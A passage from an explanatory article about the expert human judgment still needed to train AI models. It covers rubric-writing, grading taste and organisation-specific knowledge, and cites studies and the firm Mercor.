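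However capable a model becomes, someone has to decide what it should aim for. Suppose it correctly calculates that exactly one in 2,000 children with the boy's symptoms has a dangerous infection. Sending them all to hospital would catch that case, but it would also cause 1,999 unnecessary visits, frighten families and make other patients wait longer. More medical knowledge cannot settle whether that is worth it. Doctors' views matter, but so do those of parents and of whoever runs the hospital.

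A teacher's rubric may also depend on a purpose that a model cannot guess from the question. *Rubric Spans are Label Representations* (2026) describes a biology exercise in which the human rubric counted how many scientific questions a pupil asked and how varied they were. The model's rubric instead rewarded deep understanding and specific biological concepts. Both sets of criteria are reasonable, but only the human rubric matched the purpose of the exercise. In most tests on unfamiliar questions, the model's rubrics led to less accurate grading than the human ones.

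Writing down goals and standards does not necessarily take many expert hours. Anthropic guided a whole training run with 16 principles. If models become good at applying general instructions to particular cases, a professional body might need only a few committees to set standards for its field, instead of thousands of members writing rubrics. Labs would still need people, but vendors would have much less expert work to sell.

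Taste may take more work to teach, because people often recognise good writing without being able to say what makes it good. Mercor has offered poets $150 an hour to grade models' poems. Cowen objected that, according to the philosopher Immanuel Kant, taste is what no rubric can capture. Foody answered that poets could instead pick the better poem in each pair until the model learned their preferences. Cowen also asked why today's poets should set the standard, since he prefers much older poetry, and buying more judgments from living poets would not answer that objection.

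Labs may need experts longest for their knowledge of how a particular organisation works. Foody distinguishes knowing how to do a task from knowing how a specific company does it, with its own systems, rules and standards. A paediatrician knows when a feverish child needs to be seen, but only a clinic's staff know which nurse answers calls at night or when its doctors want to hear about a case. A model could not learn this from public text or general practice, and the knowledge changes whenever the clinic changes its routines.

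Organisations may not have to hire anyone to write such knowledge down. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues, 2026) tried to recover reviewers' unwritten criteria from the comments they leave on drafts. A model reads past comments and proposes a rubric. It then uses the rubric to predict what the reviewer would say about other passages, and revises the rubric where its predictions are wrong. The predictions scored an average of 2.90 out of 10 without a rubric and 4.93 with the final one, across nine sets of documents.

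The method worked much less well on comments written by people. The score rose only from 3.00 to 3.42 on reviews of research proposals, which is within the variation between runs, and from 7.98 to 8.71 on student essays. The largest gain, from 1.18 to 7.43, was on cybersecurity documents, where a model had generated the comments from an existing rubric. Those comments follow explicit rules, while a human reviewer may also react to things that no rule describes.

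If such methods improve, a company could teach a model its own practices using the corrections its employees already make. The experts would then be people the company already pays. Mercor is trying to win some of this business by helping companies test agents on their own workflows and adapt open models to those workflows, but most of its revenue still comes from the AI labs.
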